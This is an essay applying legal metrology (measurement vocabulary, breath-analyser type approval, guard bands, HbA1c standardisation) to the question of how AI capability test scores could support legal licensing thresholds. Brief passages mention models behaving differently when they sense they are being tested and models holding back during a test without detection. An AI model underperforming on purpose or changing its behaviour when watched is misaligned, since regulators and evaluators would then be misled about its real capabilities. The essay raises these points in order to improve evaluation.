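# Metrology and AI evaluation: what would make capability tests fit for legal thresholds

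## What a legal measurement requires and how AI capability tests work

Metrology is the science of measurement. Legal metrology consists of the rules that let a court or regulator act on a measured number, such as the weight on a shop scale or a driver's breath-alcohol reading, and the testing and inspection that enforce those rules. An AI capability test also produces a number, usually a percentage. It uses a set of tasks and a scoring procedure to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable test whose scores people compare across models.

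Suppose a law required a licence for any model scoring above 70% on a named test of hacking skill. A government laboratory tests a new model and gets 72%, but the developer runs the same tasks and gets 67%. Before enforcing the law, the regulator would need to know what the percentage refers to, why it is a measure of hacking skill, how much the score would change if the laboratory repeated the test a week later, why the two results differ, and whether customers are still using the model that the laboratory tested. Metrologists have faced the same questions about weights, lengths and blood samples, and have agreed on terms for them.

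### The vocabulary, on a shop scale

Most of those terms come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) in 2012. Its companion text, ISO/IEC's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM, 2008), gives general rules for evaluating and stating uncertainty. The GUM's scope includes measurements for "complying with and enforcing laws and regulations".

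The measurand is the quantity that one intends to measure. When a shop weighs a bag of apples, the measurand is the mass of the apples, but that definition leaves open whether to include the bag or the water left on the apples after washing. In the VIM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, so a metrologist who measures the rod at 23 °C has to correct the result because the rod's length changes with temperature. Details missing from the definition create definitional uncertainty, which sets a practical minimum for the uncertainty of any measurement of that quantity, even with a better instrument.

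Error is the measured value minus a reference value. If an inspector puts a 1 kg standard weight on the scale and the display shows 1.004 kg, the error is 4 g. The apples have no reference value, so nobody knows the error. The inspector can instead give the measurement uncertainty, a range of values that can reasonably be attributed to the measurand, covering all known sources of error. Part of the uncertainty comes from the statistics of repeated weighings, and the rest comes from other information, such as a calibration certificate or what the owner knows about the scale's drift. Repeated weighings can't replace this other information, because a scale that reads 4 g high will give closely agreeing results all day, and the average of a hundred of them will still be 4 g high.

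The definition of uncertainty is still debated. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains both texts, considered redefining it as the doubt that remains after a measurement. About 450 people responded at a webinar in July 2025, and two thirds liked the idea, though half wanted more justification. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the drafters of the next VIM kept the existing mathematical definition for now. That definition is probably more useful for legal purposes, since a regulator can compare a number with a limit.

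Calibration has two steps. The first is to place known weights on the scale and record how its readings relate to their values, including the uncertainties of both. The second is to use that relation to turn any later reading into a result. Traceability means that an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links a result to a reference, with uncertainty stated at each step. The inspector's weight has a certificate from a laboratory, whose own weights have certificates from a better one, and so on up to a national metrology institute, which keeps a country's measurement standards. A 1 kg standard near the top of such a chain can have a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 3 micrograms, and uncertainty grows further down the chain. OIML notes that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody made a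 mistake.

When a test can't be checked with a weight, laboratories check or calibrate it with a reference material, which is a stable and uniform sample of something such as human serum. The material is certified if an authoritative body supplies it with documents that give an assigned value, such as the serum's cholesterol level, and the uncertainty of that value. A laboratory can use serum without an assigned value to check whether its results are consistent, but not whether they are correct.

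Getting the same answer twice has two meanings. Repeatability is the agreement between results from the same procedure, operators, instrument and place over a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when the places, operators and instruments differ. For two results x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, and with errors unrelated to each other, the VIM's test of compatibility is

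|x₁ − x₂| < k · √(u₁² + u₂²)

where k is a multiple chosen in advance, say 2. In the licensing example the two scores differ by 5 points. If each has a standard uncertainty of 2 points, the right-hand side is 5.7 and the laboratories do not really disagree. If each has an uncertainty of 1 point, it is 2.8 and they do. In that case either somebody got a measurement wrong, perhaps by understating its uncertainty, or the object changed between the two measurements.

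### The steps of a capability test

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide to current practice. It covers tests graded by software, often another language model. The Network, founded in November 2024, is a group of government AI institutes.

The evaluator begins by choosing tasks, which may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended problems and vary in subject, difficulty and number. If the tasks are too easy, all strong models score near the top and the test can't distinguish between them. If the tasks have leaked into a model's training data, the model may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Vagueness about what is being tested is a larger problem. Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation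 Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations never state precisely what they measured. For instance, a claim about mathematical reasoning may rest on accuracy at answering maths problems. Whether that accuracy supports the claim is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

The test setup also includes the prompt, the tools and the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write while working (a token is a word or a piece of one). Together these make up elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Other settings include temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before answering. More reasoning effort generally raises scores. Safeguards may be on or off. The company hosting the model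 also matters, since different hosts may run the same model with different numerical precision or limits on text length.

The International Network recommends scoring every model identically but allows more flexibility in prompts, because a model's result on a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. This is awkward for lawmakers, because identical prompts are easy to write into a regulation but will understate some models' capabilities. Tailored prompts get closer to the most a model can do, but the score then depends partly on the skill and patience of whoever tailored them. Tailoring can also go too far and fit the prompt to the particular questions. To address this, the Network recommends tuning prompts on roughly 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluators have not looked at. This is sensible, but the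 final score varies more because it is based on fewer items.

The evaluator then runs the model several times on each item, because outputs vary even at temperature zero. One cause is the way a host groups incoming requests into batches. More runs cost more, so the evaluator has to compromise on how many to make.

Capability tests use two main scoring methods. In exact match, a program compares the model's answer with a key, which works for a number or a letter. Free text needs a judge model, a second language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Judge models can differ from one another, and the same one can grade the same answer differently a second time, so the guide calls for checking their grades against human grades on a representative sample.

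Last, the evaluator combines the grades into one figure, usually a mean. The choice of method can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each item on any one try, the tries are independent, and it gets five tries per item. Its expected mean score is 30%. If an item counts as solved when at least one try succeeds, the expected score is 83%. If it counts only when most of the tries succeed, the expected score is 16%. Under a 70% limit, the model would need a licence only if one success per item were enough, even though its answers are the same in all three cases.

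### Instrument, object and measurand

The two halves fit together as follows.

| Metrology | Shop scale | AI capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Measured object | The apples | The model, in a stated version |
| Measurand | Their mass | The capability, under stated conditions |
| Instrument | The scale | The test: tasks, settings and scoring |
| Reading | The number on the display | The score |
| Reference | A standard weight | No settled counterpart |
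| Reproducibility | Another inspector, another scale | Another laboratory running the test |

The row on references is the weakest. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from NPL, the UK's national metrology institute, acknowledges that physical measurement has had its infrastructure for over a century and that digital measurement has no equivalent.

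The conditions of a test need to be sorted into those that help define the measurand and those that only disturb the reading. In the steel rod example, the rod's temperature is the first kind and the micrometer's temperature is the second. A token budget is like the rod's temperature, because a model can do more with more tokens, so a law would have to specify the budget. A harsh judge model is like the micrometer's temperature, because it lowers the score without changing the model. Published scores often mix the two kinds of condition, so a reader cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a more capable model or a more lenient grader.

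Capability may not be a quantity in the way mass is. A model that scores 80% is not in any obvious sense twice as capable as one that scores 40%. Capability may instead be what the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) calls an ordinal quantity. Such quantities, which include octane number and Rockwell hardness, are defined by an agreed procedure and can be used to rank things, but their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. A legal threshold can use an ordinal quantity because it needs only an order and a cut-off. However, the quantity is defined entirely by the procedure, so two laboratories that use different prompts may be measuring different quantities under the same name.

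Measuring an object can also change it. A voltmeter draws current from a battery and so lowers the voltage being measured, but an engineer who knows the internal resistances can calculate what the voltage would be without the meter. AI models may likewise behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any awareness of testing that a model expresses, and warns that a model may be aware without expressing it. Evaluators have no known quantity with which to correct for this effect, so for now they must judge how much it adds to the uncertainty.

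### An early proposal: benchmarks as instruments

Proposals to hold AI tests to these standards predate current models. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) pointed out that engineers do not report a length without knowing the instrument's precision (how much repeated readings scatter) and resolution (the smallest change it can detect). AI researchers, by contrast, routinely ranked systems by small differences in benchmark scores without asking whether the benchmark could detect differences that small.

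As their example, Welty and colleagues used WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. A system's score is the rank correlation between its own ratings and the human averages, where 1 means the two orders are identical. Four published systems appeared to show progress, with scores of 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841. Welty and colleagues then scored each system against the individual raters instead of the average. Each system's score varied by about 0.4 between the rater who matched it least and the one who matched it most, and no difference between any two systems was statistically significant. On resolution, they found that two word pairs had to be about 1.8 points apart before a second panel reliably agreed on which was more similar. Nearly half of all possible comparisons in the list involve a smaller gap.

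The significance test may be too pessimistic because it appears to treat the four systems' results as unrelated samples, although all four were scored against the same raters. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive. The reproducibility experiment is more relevant to law. The researchers collected the human ratings two more times and rescored the systems each time. The systems ranked in the same order both times, but their scores fell to between 0.643 and 0.748 with the first new set of ratings, and to between 0.563 and 0.670 with the second. Some of the change came from events in the world since the original ratings. For example, the rating for the pair "Arafat" and "peace" dropped from 6.73 to 1.19.

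A stable ranking may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which system is best, but a fixed legal threshold depends on each system's actual score. If a rule had set the limit at 0.70, all four systems would have crossed it on the original ratings, three on the first repeat and none on the second, even though the systems had not changed.

### Conditions for a regulatory-grade test

Legal metrology adds safeguards of its own, among them type approval (official examination of an instrument design before legal use) and guard bands (margins between the legal limit and the reading at which officials act). Both presuppose a measurement that is already in good order. For a capability test, that means five things:

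1. A defined quantity. The rule names the capability and the conditions that belong to it, such as tools, token budget and method of averaging, and there is evidence that the score reflects that capability.
2. Stated uncertainty. The range covers the choice of tasks, the elicitation and the judge as well as the scatter between runs, and it is narrow enough to support a decision near the limit.
3. Reference standards. Laboratories can check their tests against something stable with an assigned value, or against an agreed reference procedure.
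4. Agreement between laboratories. Independent laboratories testing the same model get results that are compatible within their stated uncertainties.
5. A stable object. The model in use is the model that the laboratory tested, or the regulator can tell when it has changed.

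## Breath-alcohol analysers: how a measured number becomes enforceable

An evidential breath analyser measures the alcohol in a driver's breath, and its reading can serve as proof in court. The model rules for these instruments are OIML's Recommendation 126 (R 126). *Evidential breath analysers Part 1* (OIML, 2021) sets the requirements, and *Evidential breath analysers Part 2* (OIML, 2021) describes the tests that show whether an instrument meets them. Countries give the rules legal force by adopting them. In Australia, the National Measurement Institute (2025) did this by reissuing the text with its own changes marked.

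LNE, a French testing and certification laboratory, divides the control of such instruments into three stages: the design, the newly made unit and the instrument in use. Officials examine the analyser at each stage. The direct counterpart in AI is therefore approval of a capability test and the laboratory that runs it, rather than approval of a model. A licensing law would then apply the approved test to models, as a drink-driving law applies an approved analyser to drivers.

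### The quantity and the sample

The analyser measures the mass of ethanol per litre of air at the end of a long breath, in milligrams per litre (mg/L). This air is close in composition to the air deep in the lungs, where gases pass between blood and breath. The analyser accepts a sample only if the driver blows at least 1.2 litres, for at least three seconds, without letting the flow drop too low. It must also detect alcohol left in the mouth by a recent drink or mouthwash, which would make the reading too high.

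The analyser only has to measure alcohol concentration, not drunkenness, because lawmakers have decided that a certain concentration is a good enough sign of danger. A law on AI could likewise set a threshold for the score on a named test, leaving lawmakers to defend the link between score and danger. That link would be easier to break, however, because a developer can train a model on tasks resembling those in the test, which may raise its score without making it much more dangerous.

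Ethanol does not react to being measured, but drivers can, and OIML acknowledges that a breath sample depends on the person's willingness and physical ability to blow. If a driver blows weakly or stops early, the analyser's flow meter detects the problem and the driver gets an error message instead of a low reading. A model that holds back during a capability test gets an ordinary low score, because evaluators have no equivalent way to detect a bad sample.

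### A gas of known strength

To find an analyser's error, a laboratory needs artificial breath that contains a known amount of alcohol. One common method is to bubble air through flasks of water and ethanol at 34 °C, the temperature of breath. In a dilute solution, the ratio between the ethanol in the air and the ethanol in the liquid depends only on temperature. One of the formulas that OIML gives is

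β = 0.04145 × 10⁻³ · γ · e^(0.06583 t)

where β is the concentration in the gas, γ the concentration in the liquid (both in mg/L) and t the temperature in °C. At 34 °C, a solution with 1.03 grams of ethanol per litre produces a gas of 0.40 mg/L. Laboratories connect several flasks in a row because the passing air carries ethanol away. The first flask weakens soonest, and the later ones keep the outgoing gas steady for longer.

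A bath that is 1 °C too warm makes the gas nearly 7% too strong, which is more than the error that the rules allow a new analyser at 0.40 mg/L. OIML therefore limits the uncertainty of the gas to a third of the analyser's permitted error. The reference value is also partly a convention, because a second formula, which some countries may require, gives a value about 1% higher for the same solution. This difference does little harm, because it is small compared with the permitted error and a country can tell all its laboratories to use the same formula.

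AI testing has no equivalent of this reference gas, because no laboratory can prepare a model with a known amount of hacking ability. Several later steps of the breath-alcohol regime depend on having such a reference.

### Approving the design

For type approval, the manufacturer submits at least one production unit, with drawings, a description of the software and a sealing plan. Nobody may adjust the unit from the start of the tests until the end.

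The accuracy test uses eight gases, from almost no alcohol up to 1.90 mg/L, with at least 20 measurements in a row on each. Every reading must fall within the maximum permissible error, the largest difference from the reference value that the rules allow. For a new analyser, this is 0.020 mg/L for concentrations up to 0.40 mg/L, and 5% of the reference value from there to 2 mg/L. The limit applies to each reading rather than to the average because a driver gets only one result. The standard deviation of the readings may be at most a third of the maximum permissible error.

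The laboratory also tests for things that might disturb the reading. It measures the same concentration every two weeks for six months to check for drift. It adds acetone and other vapours that a sensor might register as ethanol, exposes the analyser to heat, cold and radio waves, and drops portable models from one metre. To calculate the effect of a disturbance, it subtracts the analyser's error under normal conditions from its error under the disturbance. Both errors are measured against the same reference value, which cancels out, so the result is the difference between the two average readings.

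AI testers could adopt the disturbance tests now, even without a reference value. A laboratory could run one model on one test, replace the judge model or the hosting company, and record how much the score changes. An approval rule could then limit that change. The accuracy test does not carry over, because it needs a true value for comparison. Type approval of an AI test could show that its scores are steady under changes that should not matter, but the scores might all be wrong by the same amount.

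### Checking each unit

Type approval covers a design. At initial verification, an inspector then checks that each new unit conforms to the approved type and reads correctly. OIML recommends testing at least three gas concentrations, with three measurements each, using standards with traceable calibration. National authorities decide how often to repeat the check. For later verifications and analysers in use, the permissible error rises by half, to 0.030 mg/L or 7.5%.

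A capability test is mostly software, so copies of it do not vary the way manufactured sensors do, but laboratories differ in computing budget and skill at elicitation. Verification in AI would therefore mainly mean checking the laboratories. Besides requiring accreditation (formal recognition that a laboratory is competent), a regulator could have each laboratory test the same model before accepting its results.

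OIML also lets countries verify an analyser only near the legal limit, since that is where an error changes the outcome. AI regulators could do the same. If the limit is 70%, a test has to be reliable for models that score around 70%, and its reliability for models that score 20% or 95% matters much less.

### Sealed software and records for the court

An approved analyser could still give false readings if someone changed its software afterwards. R 126 requires the software to have a version number and a hash or checksum, a short code that is computed from the software and changes when the software does. The approval certificate lists both. The analyser checks its software at start-up and stops measuring if it detects a change. Installing an update breaks a seal, and police may not use the analyser for legal purposes again until an inspector has verified and resealed it.

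OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (D 31, 2023) sets general rules for such software. It forbids hidden functions and requires a record of any intervention. One way to keep that record is an audit trail, a log that nobody can erase, showing the time of each change and the setting's old and new values.

Countries may also require a record of each test. R 126 requires a printout to identify the instrument and give the date, the time, and the result with its unit. An analyser that stores results for legal use must be able to hold at least 1,000 of them and protect them against tampering. If the final result is calculated from several readings, the analyser must store those readings too, so that an expert for the defence can repeat the calculation.

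Most of this applies to AI testing with little change. A laboratory can compute hashes for the tasks, prompts and scoring code, and keep a log of every run and grade. The first of two difficulties is the judge model. If a laboratory uses one over the internet, it can't compute a hash of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or stop the provider from changing them. If it has a copy, it can use a procedure already in D 31. The example there is a measuring instrument with a neural network whose weights change from time to time. After each change, the instrument logs a new hash of all the weights, and the owner keeps the matching file for as long as the law requires.

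The other difficulty is that disclosing the full record of a capability test can spoil the test. A developer's lawyer who inspects the record sees the tasks, and the developer could then train on them. Breath tests avoid this problem because a driver's lawyer can learn which gas the laboratory used without affecting the next calibration. For capability tests, courts would have to restrict who may read the record, which weakens one of the protections that make breath tests acceptable as evidence.

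### Who bears the risk near the limit

Germany sets the drink-driving limit for most drivers at 0.25 mg/L of alcohol in breath, the same limit that OIML assumes in one of its test procedures for R 126. At this concentration, R 126 allows an error of up to 0.020 mg/L for a new analyser and 0.030 mg/L, or 12% of the limit, for one in service. A driver at 0.22 mg/L could therefore get a reading of 0.25 mg/L from a compliant analyser in service.

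OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), written by JCGM as its guide 106, covers what officials should do about such cases. The simplest rule, simple acceptance, is to compare the reading directly with the limit. It is also called shared risk, because both sides accept that some decisions will be wrong. When the reading is almost exactly at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%.

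A guard band, a set margin between the legal limit and the reading used for a decision, reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. With guarded rejection, officials act only when the reading is over the limit by that margin, so they punish fewer innocent people but miss more offenders. With guarded acceptance, they clear a case only when the reading is under the limit by that margin. OIML illustrates guarded rejection with a police radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a car has exceeded 100 km/h, the police should act only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

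The same method works for breath. Suppose that the standard uncertainty is 0.010 mg/L, that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that the police know nothing else about the driver. The chance that the driver is really at or above 0.25 mg/L is then:

| Reading (mg/L) | Chance of being at or above the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.260 | 84% |
| 0.270 | 98% |
| 0.281 | 99.9% |

A margin of 0.030 mg/L would equal the permissible error in service. If police acted only on readings of 0.28 mg/L or above, an analyser within that error could not give such a reading to a driver under the limit.

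R 126 does not prescribe such a margin, but it contains smaller protections. The analyser cuts off the third decimal instead of rounding, so 0.249 becomes 0.24. Countries may also require two breaths at least two minutes apart and use the lower result. If a driver is exactly at the limit, random error will put both readings at or over it about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single reading. A second breath does not protect against a calibration error, which affects both readings alike.

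The two results are also a check on each other. Under one of OIML's procedures, when both are at or over the limit the analyser computes

R = |1 − β₂/β₁| / t

where β₁ and β₂ are the first and second results and t is the time between them in minutes. If R is 0.03 or more, the readings have changed too fast, probably because of alcohol in the mouth, and the analyser cancels the test. Readings of 0.31 and then 0.29 four minutes later give 0.016, so the result stands, and a country that uses the lower value would record 0.29.

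In the licensing example from the previous section, the limit was 70%, the government laboratory measured 72% and the developer measured 67%. Suppose each score has a standard uncertainty of 2 points. Under simple acceptance, only the government's score would require a licence. If the regulator must be 95% sure that a model is over the limit before demanding a licence, it needs a score of at least 73.3%, so neither score would require one. If the regulator instead exempts a model only when it is 95% sure that the model is under the limit, the model needs a score of 66.7% or less to be exempt, so both scores would require a licence.

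Criminal law has good reason to give a driver the benefit of the doubt. A regulator that wants to keep dangerous models off the market could reasonably resolve doubt against the developer. Either choice can be fair if lawmakers make it openly and in advance.

All of these calculations need a figure for the uncertainty. OIML describes a laboratory that tests animals for the steroid nandrolone, with a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds a known amount of the drug, close to the limit, to ten clean samples. The results have no significant bias and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the laboratory treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above. An AI laboratory can calculate the scatter of ten scores, but it has no samples with a known value to check them for bias.

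### A failure in Massachusetts

The Office of Alcohol Testing, part of the Massachusetts state police crime laboratory, is responsible for the state's breath analysers. Its *Approved Breath Testing Instruments* lists one model, the Draeger Alcotest 9510. According to New Hampshire Public Radio, a lawyer in one drink-driving case asked for data on these analysers and noticed discrepancies. The cause was faulty calibration, though the state police at first suggested that the officers using the analysers had made mistakes. Beginning in March 2015, several district attorneys stopped using the results.

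That August, according to the ruling in *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, a chief justice combined 531 cases in which defendants disputed the reliability of the Alcotest 9510. The judge granted only part of their request to exclude the results. It then emerged that the office had failed to disclose evidence. The Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* reports that the judge believed the office's conduct had undermined public trust and deprived the defendants of a fair hearing on the science.

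The prosecution and the defence agreed that the office would apply for accreditation and give defendants wider access to its records, and that the state would pay to notify more than 27,000 people. Prosecutors would also stop relying on the analysers in pending cases, with exceptions such as homicides. The exclusion lasted until the office had carried out steps that the court ordered. According to the state's notice *Draeger Alcotest 9510 OUI cases*, the exclusion covers every breath test in Massachusetts from June 2011 to 18 April 2019, and people convicted on such a test may be able to challenge the outcome.

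One of them was a driver named Hallinan, whose case *Admissibility of Breath Test Results* summarises for police. Hallinan's reading in October 2013 was 0.23 in the American unit of blood alcohol, where the usual limit is 0.08. Hallinan admitted to the facts a month later but tried to withdraw the plea after learning of the misconduct. The appeal led to a 2023 ruling by the state's highest court on how to reassess such convictions. A guard band would have made no difference to a reading almost three times the limit. Guard bands also allow only for known uncertainty, and nobody in Massachusetts could say how uncertain the readings were.

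A defence lawyer found the fault by looking at the data, after the regime's own checks had missed it. The remedy was expensive because one office had served the whole state. If a single government laboratory ran the legal test for all AI models, one hidden mistake in its scoring code could cast doubt on every decision the test had supported. AI developers would be better placed than drivers to find such a mistake because they can rerun a test on their own models, provided the laboratory gives them enough information to do so.

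### What legal metrologists have written about AI

Legal metrologists have begun to write about AI, but mostly about AI inside measuring instruments rather than tests of what an AI model can do. The fullest treatment is *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (2025), by Florian Thiel of PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. It examines when a measuring instrument that contains AI falls under the EU's AI Act.

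Thiel concludes that it seldom does. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and its list of product laws that can make a system high-risk leaves out the two EU directives on measuring instruments. The Act also lists fields of use. Breath analysers are used in one of these, law enforcement, but the Act names only five kinds of system in that field, such as lie detectors and tools for predicting who will offend. In Thiel's view, none of the five includes a measuring function. This is less clear for one of them, systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, because an AI module that decided whether a breath sample was valid would be doing something similar.

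According to Thiel, learning after approval is the feature of AI least familiar to legal metrology. D 31 distinguishes settings shared by every unit of a type from settings specific to one unit, such as a calibration adjustment. Unit-specific settings may change in use if the instrument records each change. Learning that alters only these settings could therefore continue after approval, while learning that alters the shared settings or the network's structure would need a new certificate. No self-adapting instruments exist in legal metrology yet, so the question is still hypothetical. Thiel expected these rules to move into the software guide of WELMEC, the European association of legal metrology authorities. WELMEC's *Guide 7.2 Software Guide* (2026) is mainly for instruments under EU directives, but countries may also apply it to instruments they regulate themselves, such as breath analysers.

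Thiel also warns that manufacturers may not exploit the permissible error, for example by using machine learning to keep every reading at the end of the range that favours one party. A rule for capability tests would need a similar ban, because a laboratory allowed to choose among several prompts or token budgets could always choose those that give its client the lowest score.

Two passages of the AI Act concern the measurement of AI itself. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, refers to legal metrology and calls for work with international partners on measurement indicators for AI. Thiel sees an opportunity for the Commission, WELMEC and OIML to cooperate. Both passages deal with high-risk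 systems, and neither sets a numeric limit or specifies who would approve a test. The Act does set a numeric threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, but it applies to the computing power used in training, not to a test score. The duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed. OIML's *AI Regulation*, updated in October 2026, gives the new starting dates as December 2027 for the listed fields of use and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

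The stated subject of OIML's *Guidance on AI and legal metrology* (2026) is AI in measurement and in the assessment of instruments, for example a language model that helps officials check a manufacturer's documents. *Legal Metrology in the Age of AI Regulation 2024/1689* (2025), from the Dutch certification body NMi, raises similar concerns about instruments that change after approval, biased algorithms, and assessors who know too little about AI. OIML's *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning* cites Thiel for the view that smart meters containing AI are high-risk, but Thiel's article argues that they are not, because meters have no safety function.

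This work applies directly to one part of a capability test, the judge model that grades answers. The judge is an AI module inside a measuring instrument, and a regulator could require its weights to stay fixed, as D 31 does for settings common to a type. Fixing them would not show that the judge grades correctly. OIML acknowledges that knowing a model's weights does not let an assessor predict how it will perform in complex situations, and calls this a challenge for any regulatory framework. An approving body would have to test the judge on answers that people had already graded and decide how much disagreement to allow.

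## Glycated haemoglobin: how a method-dependent test gained a diagnostic threshold

The rules for breath analysers depend on a gas of known strength, and AI testing has nothing like it. The glycated haemoglobin blood test for diabetes also had no agreed reference when it went on sale in 1978, and laboratories got different numbers from the same blood. By 2010 doctors were diagnosing the disease with a single threshold of 6.5%. That threshold is a medical recommendation, not a law, but it rests on the same kind of evidence that a legal limit would need.

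### One blood sample, several answers

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Glucose in the blood slowly attaches to haemoglobin, and the more glucose there is, the larger the share of haemoglobin that carries it. A red cell circulates for about 120 days, so this share reflects a person's average glucose over the previous two or three months, and a meal before the test makes little difference.

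HbA1c is one form of glycated haemoglobin, with glucose attached to the amino acid at the end of one of the protein's chains. Glucose also attaches at other places, and laboratories did not all count the same ones. Sacks, Arnold and colleagues (2023) explain in *Guidelines and Recommendations for Laboratory Analysis* that some methods separate molecules by electric charge and others by structure. Some count only HbA1c, while others count all haemoglobin that carries glucose. Laboratories also used to report HbA1, which combines HbA1c with two related forms. In 1993, according to *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*, only half of the laboratories surveyed reported HbA1c or an equivalent.

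Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in what was measured, and better instruments would not have removed it. But *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results*, which analyses surveys from around 1989, describes very large variation among laboratories using the same type of method, as well as between types.

### From a trial to a threshold

In 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) gave people a strong reason to fix this. The nine-year trial tested whether intensive treatment aimed at near-normal glucose protected people with type 1 diabetes from complications. Each 10% cut in HbA1c, for example from 8% to 7.2%, was associated with a 44% lower risk of worsening retinal damage. A British trial later found comparable benefits in type 2 diabetes.

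These figures were hard to use outside the trial. A doctor whose patient had a result of 8% could not tell whether the trial's laboratory would also have reported 8%. In April 1993 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to solve the problem. According to NGSP's *Background*, the subcommittee recommended using the trial's own assay (its laboratory procedure) as an interim reference rather than waiting for a better method. This was practical because a follow-up study still had the equipment running. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, now known only as NGSP, began work in 1996. Its primary reference laboratories still use the trial's assay.

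NGSP works mainly through manufacturers. A central laboratory sets the calibration and monitors the other reference laboratories, which measure fresh blood alongside each manufacturer's method. To keep its certificate, a method must come within 5% of the expected result on at least 36 of 40 samples each year, according to Genzen and Sacks (2024). Sending every laboratory the same calibration material would have been simpler, but when researchers tried this, it worked for some methods and not others, because processed blood can behave differently from a patient's fresh blood (a lack of what metrologists call commutability).

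The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) wanted a reference that did not depend on one trial's equipment. It set up a working group in 1995, according to *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* (2022), and approved a reference method in 2001. In this method, an enzyme cuts a fragment of six amino acids from the end of the haemoglobin chain, and the laboratory then measures the amounts of fragments with and without glucose. The method is too slow and expensive for patients' samples, so manufacturers use it only to calibrate their products.

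The two systems give different numbers for the same blood. Comparisons of pooled samples produced a conversion formula:

NGSP% = 0.915 × IFCC% + 2.152

A result of 6.5% on the trial's scale is therefore about 4.75% on the IFCC scale, usually written as 48 millimoles per mole. If the formula held down to zero, blood with no HbA1c would still read about 2% on the trial's scale, which suggests that the older assay also detects something else. The older scale remained in use after the more specific method was introduced because the evidence about complications was in the older units. US laboratories still mostly report the trial's percentages, while British laboratories use the IFCC unit.

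In 1997 a US expert committee declined to recommend HbA1c for diagnosing diabetes, largely because results from different laboratories were not comparable enough. In 2009 an international committee recommended diagnosing diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5% or above. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) followed in 2010, and the International Diabetes Federation and other bodies in 2011. Sacks and colleagues attribute the change to better standardisation and to new data on HbA1c and retinal damage.

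### How closely laboratories agree

Proficiency surveys, in which many laboratories measure the same blood, express the spread of results as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. By 2002, 98% of surveyed laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent. For most certified methods, the CV between laboratories using the same method was below 5%.

Later figures are a stricter test of agreement between laboratories because they combine all methods. In the 2010 surveys of the College of American Pathologists, the overall CV was between 3.5% and 4.2%. Rohlfing (2026), in *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data*, reports a range of 2.5% to 2.7% for the second survey of 2026. Both years included a sample close to the diagnostic threshold, and its standard deviation was 0.23 percentage points in 2010 (reference value 6.3%) and 0.16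 in 2026 (reference value 6.34%). The spread near the threshold was therefore over 40% larger when the ADA adopted it than it is now.

The grading also became stricter. Until 2007 the College compared each laboratory with others that used the same method, so a whole group could be wrong in the same direction and still pass. It then began grading against a reference value, at first allowing an error of 15%. It had cut this to 6% by 2014, and more than 95% of laboratories now pass. US federal rules on proficiency testing began to cover HbA1c only in January 2025, and they allow an error of 8%. This was a compromise after medical organisations objected to a proposed limit of 10%, which was looser than what most laboratories already achieved.

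Some disagreement between instruments remains near the diagnostic threshold. On the 2026 sample of 6.34%, the 205 laboratories using the Tosoh G8 averaged 6.55%, while the 190 using Vitros instruments averaged 6.17%. Both averages are well within the 6% grading limit, yet a typical Tosoh G8 laboratory would place this blood above the diagnostic threshold and a typical Vitros laboratory would place it below.

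Medical practice allows for this. Unless a patient clearly has very high glucose, the ADA requires a second abnormal result before diagnosis. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) set a stricter rule in 2010, which one of its officials explained to the Diabetes Mellitus Interagency Coordinating Committee in March 2011. The VHA accepted HbA1c alone only if it was at least 7% on two occasions, and otherwise required a fasting glucose test to confirm a result of 6.5% or more. The extra half a percentage point works like the guard band described for breath tests. At the same meeting, an official from the agency that runs Medicare said staff there doubted that even the best laboratories were precise enough for diagnosis.

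### A quantity defined by its procedure

A method-defined quantity has a value only relative to a specified procedure. Glycated haemoglobin on the NGSP scale is an example, because a result of 7% means that the DCCT assay would have given 7%. The IFCC later defined glycated haemoglobin in terms of a molecule, but some quantities never get such a definition.

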